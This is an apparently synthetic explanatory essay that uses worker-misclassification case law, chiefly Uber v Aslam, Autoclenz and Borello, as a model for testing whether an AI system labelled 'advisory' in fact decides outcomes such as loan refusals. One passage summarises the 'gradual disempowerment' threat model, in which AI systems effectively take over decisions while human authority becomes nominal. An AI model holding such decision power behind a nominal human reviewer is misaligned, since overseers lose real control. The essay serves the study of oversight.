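# Worker misclassification cases as a model for telling AI systems that decide from those that advise

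## Two disputed labels: independent contractor and advisory system

Worker misclassification means giving a working relationship a legal label, usually "independent contractor", that does not match how the relationship operates. For example, a courier firm might sign up its riders as independent businesses but fix their prices, choose their routes and drop anyone who turns down too many jobs. Courts have developed functional control tests, which classify a relationship by who controls what in practice, whatever the documents call it.

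A similar doubt can arise when a bank, an employer or a government office describes its AI system as advisory, meaning that the system only recommends and a named person decides. Whether that person really decides is a question of fact, and the methods courts use to classify workers may help answer it.

### Employee, worker, contractor

An employee works for a wage under a contract of employment and takes direction from the employer. An independent contractor runs a business and sells its services to customers. A plumber, for example, might quote for a job, bring her own tools and lose money if she quotes too low. Most of the rights that people associate with having a job belong only to employees.

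British law has a further category, "worker", which covers some of the people in between. The Employment Rights Act 1996 defines a worker as anyone with a contract of employment, and also anyone who undertakes to perform work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of the person's own business. The category therefore includes all employees and some self-employed people. In *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers. According to the court's summary of the case, workers have a right to the national minimum wage, paid annual leave and certain other protections. Employees have additional rights, including redundancy pay and protection from unfair dismissal.

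American federal law mostly sorts workers into two categories, employees and independent contractors. The US Department of Labor (2026) has issued a rule for minimum wage and overtime, effective from January 2027, that classifies people by whether they are in business for themselves or depend economically on a potential employer for work. Under this rule, actual practice counts for more than what the contract would permit. Other American laws use other tests, so one person can be an employee for some purposes and a contractor for others. Some states go further and presume employment unless the hiring firm proves three conditions (the ABC test).

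### What the label is worth, and to whom

In 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank close to the labour movement, estimated how much workers lose by being classified as contractors in eleven occupations where misclassification is common. For the typical American construction worker, a job is worth $62,567 a year as an employee, counting overtime, paid leave, health insurance and retirement contributions, and between $42,169 and $49,382 as a contractor. These modelled figures assume the same regular pay in both cases. The range reflects how much the firm might raise a contractor's pay to make up for the missing health and retirement benefits.

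Part of the gap is payroll tax. Social Security and Medicare (the federal pension scheme and the health scheme for older people) take 15.3% of earnings. An employer and employee split this evenly, while a contractor pays all of it. On the construction worker's median earnings of $58,360, the employer's half is about $4,460 a year, which the firm saves by calling the worker a contractor. The firm also stops paying for unemployment insurance and workplace injury insurance, and it no longer owes overtime. The firm keeps most, but not all, of what the worker loses in the institute's estimate, because part of the loss comes from bookkeeping and invoicing that a contractor has to do and nobody needed before. The estimate doesn't include a dollar value for some losses, such as the legal right to form a union.

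Misclassification also costs the public money. For each construction worker a firm misclassifies, social insurance funds collect $1,743 to $3,046 a year less than the $10,663 they would otherwise receive. This is one reason the label can't be just a private matter between the firm and the worker.

In practice, the firm alone chooses the label. It writes the standard terms, and a rider who wants the work must accept them. Atkinson and Dhorajiwala explain in *The Future of Employment*, their commentary on the Uber ruling, that if courts treated written terms as conclusive, employers could use their stronger bargaining position to deny people rights that exist because of that inequality. British employment legislation therefore stops employers from contracting out of its protections, which a false label would let them do indirectly.

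Employers caught misclassifying workers may not face much of a penalty either. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, in *Worker Misclassification* (2024), found that employers in the state faced limited consequences, that investigations sometimes took years, and that workers might recover only a fraction of the benefits they had missed, if anything. Firms that misclassify workers also have lower labour costs than their honest competitors, which the auditor called an unfair competitive advantage (Johnson, *Report calls for more coordination to prevent worker misclassification*, 2024). This spreads the incentive to misclassify, because firms that would rather classify people correctly have to compete with firms that don't.

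The Minnesota auditor has one of the better estimates of how common misclassification is, because it comes from random audits. Many other figures come partly from audits of firms already under suspicion. In 2018, 22% of the employers that the state randomly audited for unemployment insurance had misclassified at least one worker. Misclassified workers made up about 12% of the staff at employers that misclassified anyone, up from about 6% in the auditor's 2007 report, according to a passage that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted in *New report finds misclassification fraud a growing problem in Minnesota* (2024). If those employers were of average size, about 2.6% of all workers were misclassified (12% of 22%).

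This is a rough estimate, and the auditor treats the true overall rate as unknown. But it falls within the range of 1 to 4% of workers that *Getting Worker Classification Right* (Palagashvili, 2026) gives for several random or mostly random state audits. Palagashvili works at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, and favours looser classification rules, so she has a reason to prefer low numbers, but her distinction between employers and workers is right. She also notes that roughly two-thirds of the misclassifying employers in Minnesota had misclassified only one or two people, and that the auditors did not systematically establish intent. Some of the errors were probably honest. On these numbers, most people who work as contractors really are contractors.

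### The reviewer in the driver's place

Some rules restrict what an organisation may hand over to a machine. European and UK data protection law, for example, attaches conditions to solely automated decisions, meaning decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Such rules place burdens on the operator, the firm or public body that uses an AI system in reaching its decisions. It may have to hear objections, or keep enough trained staff to judge each case.

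An operator can avoid the rule honestly by having people decide, or it can leave the automation as it is, name a person as the decider and call the system advisory. The second option is cheaper as long as nobody checks whether the label is accurate, and the operator describes its own system, much as the firm writes the worker's contract. This is an inference from incentives, unsupported by a count like the one Minnesota's auditor made for employers.

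The person who formally decides after seeing the system's output is the reviewer. It is tempting to put the AI system in the worker's place in this comparison, since the system does the work, but the reviewer belongs there:

| In a misclassification case | In a dispute over an advisory system |
|---|---|
| The firm | The operator |
| The driver, on paper an independent business | The reviewer, on paper an independent decider |
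| The written contract | The operator's description of the system and of the reviewer's role |
| Employment rights | The limit on handing decisions to AI |
| Does the driver really run a business? | Does the reviewer really settle the outcome? |

The reviewer will often be an employee of the operator, but the dispute is over decision authority, the power in practice to settle the outcome of a case. British law can treat a driver as a worker if the driver's independence exists only on paper. Similarly, a system is wrongly labeled "advisory" if the reviewer's independence exists only on paper, because decision authority then lies with the system and the operator that set it up.

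Suppose a bank uses a credit score to recommend approving or refusing small loans, and its written policy names the loan officer as the decision-maker. The officer has 80 applications to get through in an eight-hour day, or six minutes each. Her screen shows the score and the recommendation but not the applicant's bank statements. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, while departing from it requires a written justification and a manager's consent. She signs the recommended decision each time. She is free to do otherwise in roughly the sense that Uber's drivers were free to decline a ride, when Uber logged them off for ten minutes if they declined too many. If the same officer had the full file, half an hour per case and the power to depart from the score on her own judgment, the bank might well be right to call her the decision-maker, even if she still agreed with the score most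 of the time.

Researchers have found workplaces at different points between those two versions of the job. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, describes clinicians who received suggested diagnoses and flagged anomalies but kept the final decision. In a second group of jobs, the system made the decision and staff had to explain it to customers. In the management cases, people organised their work around the system's output as the default directive, and one participant described the AI recommendation as the starting point. Only the clinicians' arrangement clearly fits the word "advisory". The study did not set out to catch operators using false labels, so it supports a modest claim that the human's role in the decision varies a great deal and has to be established by looking at the workplace.

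A system's output doesn't show whether the system decides or advises. A bare recommendation to hire or reject seems closer to a decision than a detailed rubric does, but *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, points out that a person may review the recommendation, while the rubric's entries can feed a rule that selects candidates automatically. According to the audit, human review requires access to the source evidence, a defined verification task and the authority to act on discrepancies. The loan officer with six minutes per case has no access to the evidence and little authority.

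The answer also bears on a larger worry about how much firms and states will hand over to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over economies and governments bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. They attribute this mainly to competition: companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind rivals that cede control, and states put the same pressure on one another. In the future they describe, many AI systems would be advisory. Politicians would ostensibly make the decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is, so human sovereignty would become nominal. Inspectors who checked only for a human signature would find nothing wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions of the thesis, including this one, and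 its gravest conclusion, that the process could end in human extinction, is far removed from decisions about loan applications. But limits on delegation still need some way of telling whether people decide, and the case for one requires accepting only that operators under competitive pressure will be drawn to the cheaper label.

The comparison between workers and AI systems is only an analogy. Employment law does not classify AI systems, and a ruling about drivers does not bind lenders that use credit scores. The method courts use in misclassification cases might carry over to AI systems, but it could carry over badly. One reason is that a misclassified driver is the person harmed by the false label, whereas if a credit-scoring system is falsely labeled advisory, the loan officer keeps her salary and the applicant goes without the loan.

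The proposal to apply employment-status tests to AI decision authority may be new. A limited search of research preprints found no earlier version, though one may well exist elsewhere, such as in law journals. The closest work it found was *Acting with AI* (2026), which uses the control test from American agency law to determine who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm. Under that test, someone who controls how the work is done is an employer and is liable for harm the hired person wrongfully causes. Someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable. A user who tells an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot chooses neither the contacts nor the terms it offers them, so the relationship looks like independent contracting. That argument treats the AI agent as the hired person to determine who is liable for its mistakes, whereas in the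 loan officer's case the hired person is a human and the question is whether she decides anything.

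## Looking past the label: what the court did in Uber v Aslam

In 2016 an employment tribunal heard the claims of Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who drove private hire cars in London for passengers booked through Uber's app. Both wanted the minimum wage and paid leave, and Aslam also claimed protection as a whistleblower under British law. About 40,000 people in the UK were driving for Uber at the time, 30,000 of them around London, so the tribunal treated the two men as a test case. They won. Uber lost three appeals, the last in February 2021, when six justices of the UK Supreme Court ruled against it unanimously in a single judgment written by Lord Leggatt.

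The parties disagreed about only one part of the statutory definition of a worker, which was whom the drivers drove for. Both sides accepted the other two parts, that the drivers did the driving themselves and that Uber was not their customer. Uber pointed to its contracts and argued that the drivers drove for the passengers.

### A booking agent on paper

Uber BV, a Dutch company, owns the app. Uber London held the licence required to accept private hire bookings in London.

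Before logging in, each driver had to accept a written agreement with Uber BV. Uber's lawyers had drafted it as a contract with "an independent company in the business of providing transportation services", although nearly all the drivers were individuals with one car. By accepting it, a driver acknowledged that he, not Uber, supplied the transport, and that each ride created a direct legal relationship between him and the passenger to which no Uber company was a party. Another clause stated that Uber did not "direct or control" him. Under the agreement, the driver charged the fare, and Uber BV collected it for him and kept a service fee, which was 20% for Aslam and Farrar. Passengers accepted separate terms, under which Uber London took their bookings as the driver's agent.

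If the paperwork was accurate, London had 30,000 small transport businesses that paid Uber for introductions. After each trip, the app also generated an invoice from the driver to the passenger. It showed the passenger's first name but no contact details, and Uber never sent it to the passenger.

But the drivers had no written agreement with Uber London, the company that recruited them, dealt with them day to day and accepted the bookings. A company can't become someone's agent just by telling a third party that it is one. The person it claims to represent has to authorise it, and there was no evidence that the drivers had ever received the passenger terms. When the judges pressed him, Uber's counsel suggested that a driver appointed Uber London as his agent when he brought his licence and insurance documents to its office. Lord Leggatt thought the natural inference was that the driver was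 applying for a job. If Uber London wasn't the drivers' agent, it must have been the one promising rides to passengers, and it needed drivers to provide them.

Lord Leggatt thought this defeated Uber's case even under ordinary contract law, so the court could have stopped there. But a ruling on that ground alone would not have settled what happens when a firm does have a properly signed agency agreement. Because the wider issue was important, he went on to ask whether a court should start from the written terms at all.

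### The precedent: Autoclenz v Belcher

The main precedent was the UK Supreme Court's *Autoclenz Limited (Appellant) v Belcher and others (Respondents)* (2011), a case about twenty valeters who cleaned cars at an auction site in Derbyshire. Their contracts with Autoclenz, the cleaning company, described them as self-employed subcontractors. In 2007 the company issued new documents, which added that a valeter could send somebody else to do the work and that neither side was obliged to offer or accept work. Either term, if genuine, would have made it very hard to call the valeters employees.

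Paul Huntington, who had cleaned cars there since 1991, signed the contract with the new clauses in May 2007. The tribunal judge strongly suspected that he hadn't read it, and Autoclenz would have offered him no more work if he had refused to sign. The site manager testified that he couldn't have run the operation without relying on the valeters to turn up, and he expected them to tell him in advance if they were unavailable. Autoclenz prepared the invoices that the valeters nominally sent to it, and raised or cut their pay rates as it saw fit. The Inland Revenue had leaned towards self-employment when it looked at the arrangements in 2004, before the new clauses. But the tribunal found that the valeters couldn't make their supposed businesses more profitable by organising themselves differently, and that they were employees.

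English contract law normally holds people to what they sign, even if they haven't read it. It makes an exception for shams, but traditionally only when both parties intended the document to mislead. Huntington had signed a form so that he could keep working, not to help Autoclenz mislead anyone. Lord Clarke, writing for the court, held that the traditional test was too narrow for employment. A tribunal should work out the true agreement from all the circumstances, of which the written document is only one, and consider which side had the power to dictate terms. He saw considerable force in an earlier judge's warning that "armies of lawyers" would otherwise insert substitution clauses as a matter of form.

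The same line of cases includes a caution that matters for anyone who relies on behaviour as evidence. A right may be genuine even though nobody has ever used it. The test is whether anyone seriously expected that a valeter might send a substitute, and a record showing that none ever did is only part of the answer. (A loan officer who has never overridden a credit score may still have a real power to do so.)

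Autoclenz left open how far a court could go when the documents and the practice agree. HMRC's *ESM7310*, a page of the tax authority's guidance on employment status, includes Lady Justice Smith's description of the normal method in its account of the case, in which a tribunal starts with the documents and may then ask whether the parties ever realistically meant to carry them out. McClelland's *A Purposive Approach to Employment Protection or a Missed Opportunity?* (2012) concluded that the ruling added bargaining power to the facts a tribunal considers but did not go as far as substantive fairness. On this narrower reading, a court corrects false paperwork but has no general licence to disregard terms because they are harsh.

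Uber built its case on that reading. In the Court of Appeal's *Uber BV & ors -v- Aslam & ors* (2018), two judges ruled for the drivers, but Lord Justice Underhill dissented and accepted Uber's reading. He argued that a tribunal may disregard a written term only if it is inconsistent with what the parties really agreed. Autoclenz was an easy case because the workers were casual and had no obligations under the contract, but the site manager said they had to turn up. In Underhill's view, there was no comparable conflict at Uber, because the drivers worked much as the documents provided, and the documents made them the passengers' contractors.

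### Why the court started from the statute

Lord Leggatt answered that the narrower reading began with the wrong question. The valeters and drivers were asserting a right to the minimum wage that Parliament had created, rather than enforcing a company's promise. A worker has that right whatever the contract provides. So the court's main task was to interpret the statute, and interpreting the agreement was secondary. Modern courts use purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute to give effect to what it was enacted to achieve. They look at the facts realistically and ask whether the statute, read that way, was meant to cover them.

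The court therefore had to identify the purpose of the legislation. Lord Leggatt had no doubt that the minimum wage, working time and whistleblowing rules are meant to protect vulnerable workers from being paid too little, made to work too long or otherwise treated unfairly. To explain why the protection extends beyond employees, he quoted a 2002 Employment Appeal Tribunal judgment by Underhill, who was then sitting as a part-time judge. According to that judgment, employees need protection because they are subordinate to their employers and dependent on them, and the category of worker covers other people whose position is substantively the same. It excludes contractors who deal at arm's length and can look after themselves.

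Subordination and dependence are hard to observe directly, but they correspond to the employer's control over pay and working conditions, which is easier to observe. Lord Leggatt called the degree of control a touchstone, though he did not treat it as indispensable. The more control a firm has over the work, the stronger the case for calling the person a worker. In an earlier case, the court had found that a solicitor who was a member of a law firm was a worker, mainly because she was an integral part of its business and couldn't offer her services to anyone else.

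The third part of the argument deals with Underhill's objection. Uber's lawyers wrote the terms, drivers had no practical chance of negotiating them, and few can have read them or understood their legal effect. If a court started from those terms and treated them as conclusive whenever the facts fitted more than one legal classification, Uber would be deciding for itself whether the minimum wage applied to its drivers. The statute exists because employers can dictate terms, so deferring to dictated terms would bring back the problem Parliament had legislated against. Lord Leggatt therefore refused to treat the contract even as a provisional starting point, and it no longer mattered that Uber's practice was broadly consistent with its paperwork.

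The statutory ban on contracting out supported the same conclusion. Under the Employment Rights Act, any term is void in so far as it purports to exclude or limit the operation of the Act, and the minimum wage and working time rules have similar provisions. Uber's contracts did not expressly deny drivers the minimum wage, but Lord Leggatt read the ban as covering any term that, viewed objectively, has the object of excluding or limiting these protections, even indirectly.

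The drivers' contract included a clause denying that Uber directed or controlled them. English law sometimes lets parties bind themselves by contract to a version of the facts that they know is untrue. If that principle applied, a driver who had accepted the clause might be barred from proving in court that Uber controlled him, however good his evidence. Lord Leggatt held that the clause was void, just as a clause stating outright that the driver was not a worker would be.

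A clause that classifies the relationship, or that is meant to keep the statute from applying, has no effect. Other written terms remain evidence, and the parties' conduct may show that they understood a document to be the real record of their obligations. Atkinson and Dhorajiwala read the ruling as switching the burden in practice, because after Autoclenz a claimant had to show that the written terms were unreal, whereas now the employer has to persuade the court to give them weight. The minimum wage legislation does presume that a claimant qualifies, much as the American ABC test presumes employment, but Lord Leggatt noted that the outcome of this case did not depend on the burden of proof.

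### Five findings about control

Lord Leggatt accepted that Uber's drivers chose when, where and how much to work, supplied their own cars, paid for fuel and insurance, and could drive for Uber's competitors. He found that these facts didn't settle whether the drivers were workers. A fruit picker who works one season and skips the next, for example, owes the farmer nothing in between but can still be an employee while picking. The relevant period was the time when a driver was working, and Lord Leggatt emphasised five of the tribunal's findings about it.

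Lord Leggatt treated pay as a matter of major importance. The app calculated each fare from time and distance, and drivers could not charge more. London's regulator does not set private hire fares, so Uber chose the price. Drivers could charge less, but Uber still took its fee on the full fare. On a £20 fare, a driver who took off £5 would have kept £11 instead of £16, and had no prospect of gaining a regular customer by doing so. Uber also set the fee, and it could refund a passenger at the driver's expense, sometimes without asking the driver what had happened.

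Second, the court found that Uber dictated both the terms of the driver's agreement with Uber and the terms on which he carried passengers, who were supposedly his own customers.

Third, Uber constrained the driver's choice of rides once he had logged on. The app showed him a passenger's first name and average rating and gave him ten seconds to accept. It withheld the destination until he had picked the passenger up, so he couldn't turn down a trip because of where it went. If he accepted fewer than about 80% of requests, he received increasingly serious warnings, and if he then declined three in a row, the app logged him off for ten minutes. Uber called the log-off a "penalty" in an internal document. Drivers who cancelled too often faced similar treatment. A system of control like this puts the people under it in a subordinate position even when the firm has a sound commercial reason for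 it. Uber's reason was that refusals kept passengers waiting, which Lord Leggatt did not doubt.

The fourth finding was that Uber had significant control over how drivers did the work. Uber vetted the cars and the app supplied the route. A driver who went another way risked losing part of the fare if the passenger complained. Passengers rated drivers from 1 to 5 after each trip. After 200 trips, drivers with an average below 4.4 faced what Uber called "quality interventions", and Uber removed them from the app if their average didn't recover. On most platforms, ratings help customers choose between suppliers. Uber's passengers couldn't choose their driver, so the ratings served only to help Uber manage drivers and decide which ones to remove.

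Fifth, Uber limited contact between drivers and passengers. They could communicate about a pick-up through the app, which hid their phone numbers. Uber prohibited drivers from exchanging contact details with passengers or contacting them after the trip, except to return lost property, and it handled payments and complaints itself. As a result, even an unusually good driver could not build up a base of regular customers.

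Together these findings meant that a driver could raise his earnings only by working longer hours while continuing to meet Uber's standards. He had almost no scope to do better through skill or enterprise, though one would expect a person in business to have it. An appeal court normally asks only whether a tribunal could reasonably have reached its conclusion. Lord Leggatt went further and wrote that the tribunal's conclusion was the only one it could reasonably have reached.

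Uber also argued that the court should give less weight to control that licensing law required. Lord Leggatt disagreed, since a driver is no less subordinate when the control is required by a regulator. If the law requires an operator to exercise that much control, this suggests that the operator can't lawfully be a mere booking agent.

The ruling on waiting time depended on the state of the market. The tribunal had counted drivers as working whenever they were logged on within their licensed area and willing to accept trips, even while they waited for one. Lord Leggatt upheld this because there was no evidence that a rival app was operating in London in 2016. If drivers had been able to wait for trips from several operators at once, the waiting time might not have counted as work.

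### Why a hotel-booking site comes out differently

A useful test must be able to show that some platforms are not employers. Lord Leggatt compared Uber with websites that take bookings for hotels and concluded that the hotels really are independent businesses.

| | Uber and its drivers | A booking site and its hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price? | Uber | The hotel |
| Who defines the service? | Uber, as a standard product | The hotel, which chooses its own level of comfort and facilities |
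| Does the customer choose the supplier? | No, the app offers the ride to the nearest driver | Yes |
| What are ratings for? | Uber uses them to manage and remove drivers | Customers use them to compare hotels |
| Can the supplier win repeat custom directly? | No, Uber prevents it | Yes |
| Who writes the standard terms, collects payment and fixes the platform's fee? | Uber | The booking site |

The last row is as important as the others. A booking site may have standard terms, handle complaints and impose rules on its suppliers without being their employer. So some of the tribunal's findings against Uber, in particular that it dictated terms and had power over refunds, can't distinguish a worker from an independent business without further evidence. The comparison depends mostly on price, the use of ratings and access to customers, which determine whether a supplier can compete on its own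 account.

### The case for Uber

Underhill's dissent is the best statement of the opposing view because he asked whether each of the tribunal's reasons was inconsistent with Uber being an agent. He thought most were not.

He compared Uber with ordinary minicab firms. In a common arrangement, the firm advertises under its own name, takes calls, sets the fares, passes each job to a self-employed driver with his own car, and charges the driver a fee. In a 2004 case about Amber Cars, a Leeds firm, a driver paid £75 a week for access to the booking system, wore a uniform and charged fixed fares. The Court of Appeal found that the firm did not employ him, even under a broad definition of employment. In a series of tax cases, nobody disputed that minicab drivers served cash customers as principals, with the firm as their booking agent. The disputes were about customers with accounts, and most of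 those decisions treated the drivers as the firm's agents. The Uber drivers' own lawyers accepted that some minicab businesses work this way and that in principle Uber could too. When the judges asked what made Uber fundamentally different, counsel for some of the drivers offered only its scale, which he described as "not decisive but relevant".

To Underhill, the individual findings looked weaker against this background. A passenger who hails a taxi doesn't know the driver's name either. The driver doesn't know the destination whether his contract is with the passenger or with Uber, so this can't show which of them it is with. Minicab firms often set fares and collect payment from account customers on behalf of drivers. Underhill also found nothing suspicious in detailed paperwork, which any prudent business would want.

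The judges also disagreed about Uber's own statements. Uber had told a London Assembly committee in written evidence that drivers "are paid a commission of 80%" of each fare, which is how one describes staff. Its witness told the tribunal that this was a typographical error. The majority in the Court of Appeal thought the statement summed up the drivers' case neatly. They also found it contrived that Uber London presented itself to the regulator as a private hire operator while arguing in court that it was part of a software-licensing business. Underhill thought phrases such as "our drivers", which the tribunal had also relied on, could equally mean drivers whom passengers found through Uber. He has a point about marketing language, which is usually loose. The commission statement is harder to explain away, because Uber made it in formal evidence and it describes how the money was divided.

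Finally, Underhill accepted that the protection of platform workers was still under public debate, but argued that any change in the law was for Parliament. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2019) noted that he thought it necessary to spell out the separate roles of courts and legislature.

The Supreme Court answered the minicab argument partly on the facts. The driver in Leeds kept the whole fare and paid a flat fee, so the firm earned nothing from individual trips, while Uber took a share of each fare. Uber had produced no evidence of an established industry practice, and the older cases had not considered whether the agency arrangement complied with London's licensing rules. Lord Leggatt's reasoning implies that Parliament had already acted by passing laws to protect people who need protection, not only those whom their employers designate.

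This reply changes the question more than it refutes Underhill. He is largely right that the findings leave open who contracted with whom, because an agent can set prices, collect money and enforce standards. But most of the same findings suggest that the drivers were subordinate to Uber and dependent on it. For example, a ten-minute lock-out for refusing work is consistent with several forms of contract, but it is a form of discipline under all of them. The statute determines which question to ask, so the outcome depends heavily on Lord Leggatt's first step.

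### Where the contract does come first

Uber relied heavily on a case in which the Supreme Court had started from the written terms. *The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs (Respondent) v Secret Hotels2* (2014) concerned value added tax (VAT) on holidays that a company known as Med sold through a website. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), a customer paid Med the full price before arriving at the hotel, and Med paid the hotel a lower sum after the holiday. The tax authority assessed Med on the full price, as if it had bought rooms and resold them. But Med's contracts described it as the hotels' agent, which would entitle it to more favourable treatment.

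Lord Neuberger, writing for the court, began with the contracts and worked out what relationship they created. He then asked whether the economic reality contradicted it. Nobody had alleged that the documents were a sham, and he found that the facts did not displace them. Med had reserved many rooms in its own name and paid for them in advance, as a reseller might, but he considered this consistent with agency, and Med won.

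This is nearly the method Uber wanted, and there are respectable reasons for it. Businesses need to be able to rely on their contracts to work out their tax in advance. Elliott, in *Graham Elliott considers Secret Hotels2 concerning VAT and agency*, welcomed the greater certainty and the limit on the tax authority's power to substitute its own view of commercial reality for what the parties had agreed.

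Lord Leggatt did not overrule the case or suggest that it was wrong, but explained that VAT law has a different policy. Businesses are generally free to choose the structure that suits them, including one that reduces their tax, unless the arrangement is abusive. Starting from the contract respects that freedom. Employment law does not give employers the same freedom, because they could then choose a legal structure under which they had no workers. He added that Med would have counted as an agent even under the employment approach, since the hotels set their own prices and competed for guests. The two approaches therefore agreed about Med, but the case does not show that they always would.

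Courts look past the form of a transaction in tax law as well as employment law, when the particular provision calls for it. Lord Leggatt took his formula for purposive interpretation from tax cases, among them a Hong Kong dispute over stamp duty. The question in either field is whether the rule would still achieve its purpose if the party who writes the documents could decide whether it applied.

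That has to be worked out rule by rule, and the ruling gives only limited help. Atkinson and Dhorajiwala welcome the approach but point out that the court stated the purpose of employment law quickly and in general terms, without explaining how a court should identify a purpose. The minimum wage, trade union rights and protection from discrimination may not all exist for the same people, so someone could be a worker under one statute and not under another. They are also wary of control as the sole proxy, since a company director may be an employee even though nobody closely controls the director's work. Not all courts elsewhere accept the approach, and Australia's High Court has put the written contract first.

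For an advisory system, then, we first need to establish the purpose of the relevant rule. Suppose a rule entitles loan applicants to have a person judge their case. If the bank could comply by calling the credit score a recommendation, the rule wouldn't protect any applicant the bank preferred to process automatically. So Lord Leggatt's reasoning would support looking at what the loan officer actually does. A rule that only required the bank to name someone accountable for each decision might be different, because the bank could comply by naming the officer even if she always followed the score.

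## Choosing the form of the test: contract first, weighing factors, or a presumption

A court that knows a rule's purpose still needs a test for deciding whom the rule covers. Some courts classify people by the rights in their written contracts, and others weigh a list of facts about how the work is done. Some statutes presume employment and require the hiring firm to prove otherwise. All three tests would treat an electrician who rewires a shop once as a contractor. They differ on workers who look partly like staff and partly like businesses, and on who should lose when the evidence is unclear.

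### Contract first: Australia in 2022

The High Court of Australia decided two cases on the same day in February 2022. *Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union v Personnel Contracting* concerned Daniel McCourt, a young British man on a working holiday who signed up with a labour-hire company in Perth. The company called him a self-employed contractor and sent him to a builder's sites to do basic labouring. *ZG Operations Australia v Jamsek* concerned two truck drivers who had worked for the same business for nearly forty years. They started as employees, but in the mid-1980s the company told them it would keep using them only if they bought their trucks and became contractors. Each man formed a partnership with his wife, and the partnerships owned the trucks and invoiced the company.

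The court applied the same method to both. If the parties have put their whole agreement in writing, and nobody argues that the document is a sham or that the parties later changed it, a judge classifies the relationship by the legal rights and duties the document created. How the parties behaved afterwards generally doesn't matter.

McCourt won even though his contract called him self-employed. The contract also gave the company the right to decide where he worked and obliged him to do the work as directed. The court gave the label little weight because those terms made him an employee. A judge can therefore put the contract first and still disregard what it calls the worker. The truck drivers lost, although they had little choice about becoming contractors. The court held that the company's stronger bargaining position did not change the rights the contract gave each side. In the Uber case,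 Lord Leggatt took nearly the opposite view, treating unequal bargaining power as a reason not to start from the contract.

The best argument for the Australian method is certainty. A firm and a worker can read their contract on the first day and find out what they owe each other. If later conduct counts, a relationship might gradually change from contracting into employment without anyone knowing when, and a firm could discover after thirty years that it owes decades of leave. Trials also cost less when judges don't have to reconstruct years of working days.

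The drawback of this certainty is that the firm usually writes the contract. McCourt's company wrote its control into the contract, but a better-advised company could leave it out and exercise control through an app or a supervisor. A court using this method would then have much less evidence of that control.

Parliament changed the method two years later. The Fair Work Legislation Amendment (Closing Loopholes No. 2) Act 2024 added section 15AA to the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment statute. Since August 2024, courts have had to identify the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship and consider how the parties carry out the contract.

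As enacted, section 15AA applies only for the purposes of the Fair Work Act, so the High Court's method still matters under other laws that use the ordinary meaning of "employee". The same worker could therefore be an employee for an unfair dismissal claim and a contractor under another statute. The section also excludes businesses, including many sole traders and partnerships, that the national system covers only because a state handed over its powers. Contractors who earn above a set threshold can opt out of it.

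### Weighing factors: the cucumber harvesters

The leading Californian example of a multi-factor test is the Supreme Court of California's *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989). Borello, a grower in Gilroy, paid wages to the people who harvested its other crops, but in the 1985 season fourteen migrant families harvested its cucumbers under a printed "Share Farmer" agreement that described them as self-employed. Each family worked a plot without supervision, caring for the plants during the harvest and picking at the hours it chose, and split the gross proceeds equally with Borello. When a state official penalised Borello for failing to insure 50 harvesters against workplace injuries, the company argued that it had bought a finished harvest from independent contractors.

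The court treated the right to control how the work is done as the most important consideration, but found that control is often of little use when applied rigidly and alone. It approved a list of further facts to consider:

- whether the hirer can dismiss the person at will
- whether the person has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in the area usually do this work under supervision
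- how much skill the work takes
- who supplies the tools and the workplace
- how long the work lasts
- whether the hirer pays by time or by the job
- whether the work is part of the hirer's regular business
- whether the parties believe they are creating an employment relationship

It also endorsed a shorter list from federal cases, which adds the person's opportunity for profit or loss through managerial skill and their investment in equipment or helpers. The judge weighs all these facts together without a formula, keeping the purpose of the statute in mind.

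By five votes to two, the court held that the harvesters were employees. Borello chose the crop, owned the land, grew the plants for most of their cycle, transported the cucumbers and dealt with the only local buyer, a pickle company. It didn't need a supervisor because the work was simple and the pay depended on picking well. The court added that a business can't escape its duties by cutting production into small steps and then claiming that it doesn't control how workers perform one of them. (A bank that chooses the data, the scoring model and the time limit, and leaves the loan officer one click, has divided up a decision in a similar way.)

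The best argument for weighing factors is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a firm might exercise control. A court that looked only for a supervisor would have missed how Borello controlled the harvest.

Justice Kaufman's dissent shows the weakness of the approach. He pointed out that the hearing record ran to 60 pages and that no harvester had testified. The two Borellos who did testify said that experienced families earned more than inexperienced ones, that the company couldn't dismiss anyone during the harvest, and that a family whose crop failed got nothing for its work. Kaufman considered the harvesters entrepreneurs who were investing their labour, while the majority considered them farmhands on piecework, even though both sides had the same undisputed testimony and largely the same list of factors. Most growers reading the two opinions would probably have struggled to predict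 the result.

The lower courts had split as well. A trial judge upheld the penalty, but the Court of Appeal found that the harvesters were contractors as a matter of law.

### The federal test and the dispute over management by app

Under federal minimum wage law, courts use a similar list of factors, known as the economic reality test, to judge whether a person is economically dependent on the hirer. The Department of Labor has repeatedly changed its published interpretation of the test.

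In January 2021 the U.S. Department of Labor issued a rule that gave most weight to two core factors. The next administration withdrew it, but a federal court in Texas held in 2022 that the withdrawal was unlawful. A replacement took effect in March 2024. The department's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) described the new analysis as more consistent with judicial precedent and the purpose of the Act. Investigators were to consider all six of its factors together. Higher Ed Dive's *DOL independent contractor final rule announced, will take effect March 11* (2024) lists them.

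In May 2025 the US Department of Labor told its investigators to stop applying the 2024 rule, but the rule remained in effect for private lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *DOL Announces Enforcement Position On Independent Contractor Rule* (2025). In February 2026 the department proposed rescinding the 2024 rule, and on 19 November it announced the final rule. The department explains that the new rule replaces the 2024 regulations with an analysis much like that of 2021. It takes effect on 22 January 2027.

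The table compares the two versions, drawing for the new rule on National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026).

| Factor | 2024 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the work | One of six factors | Core factor |
| Opportunity for profit or loss | One of six factors | Core factor |
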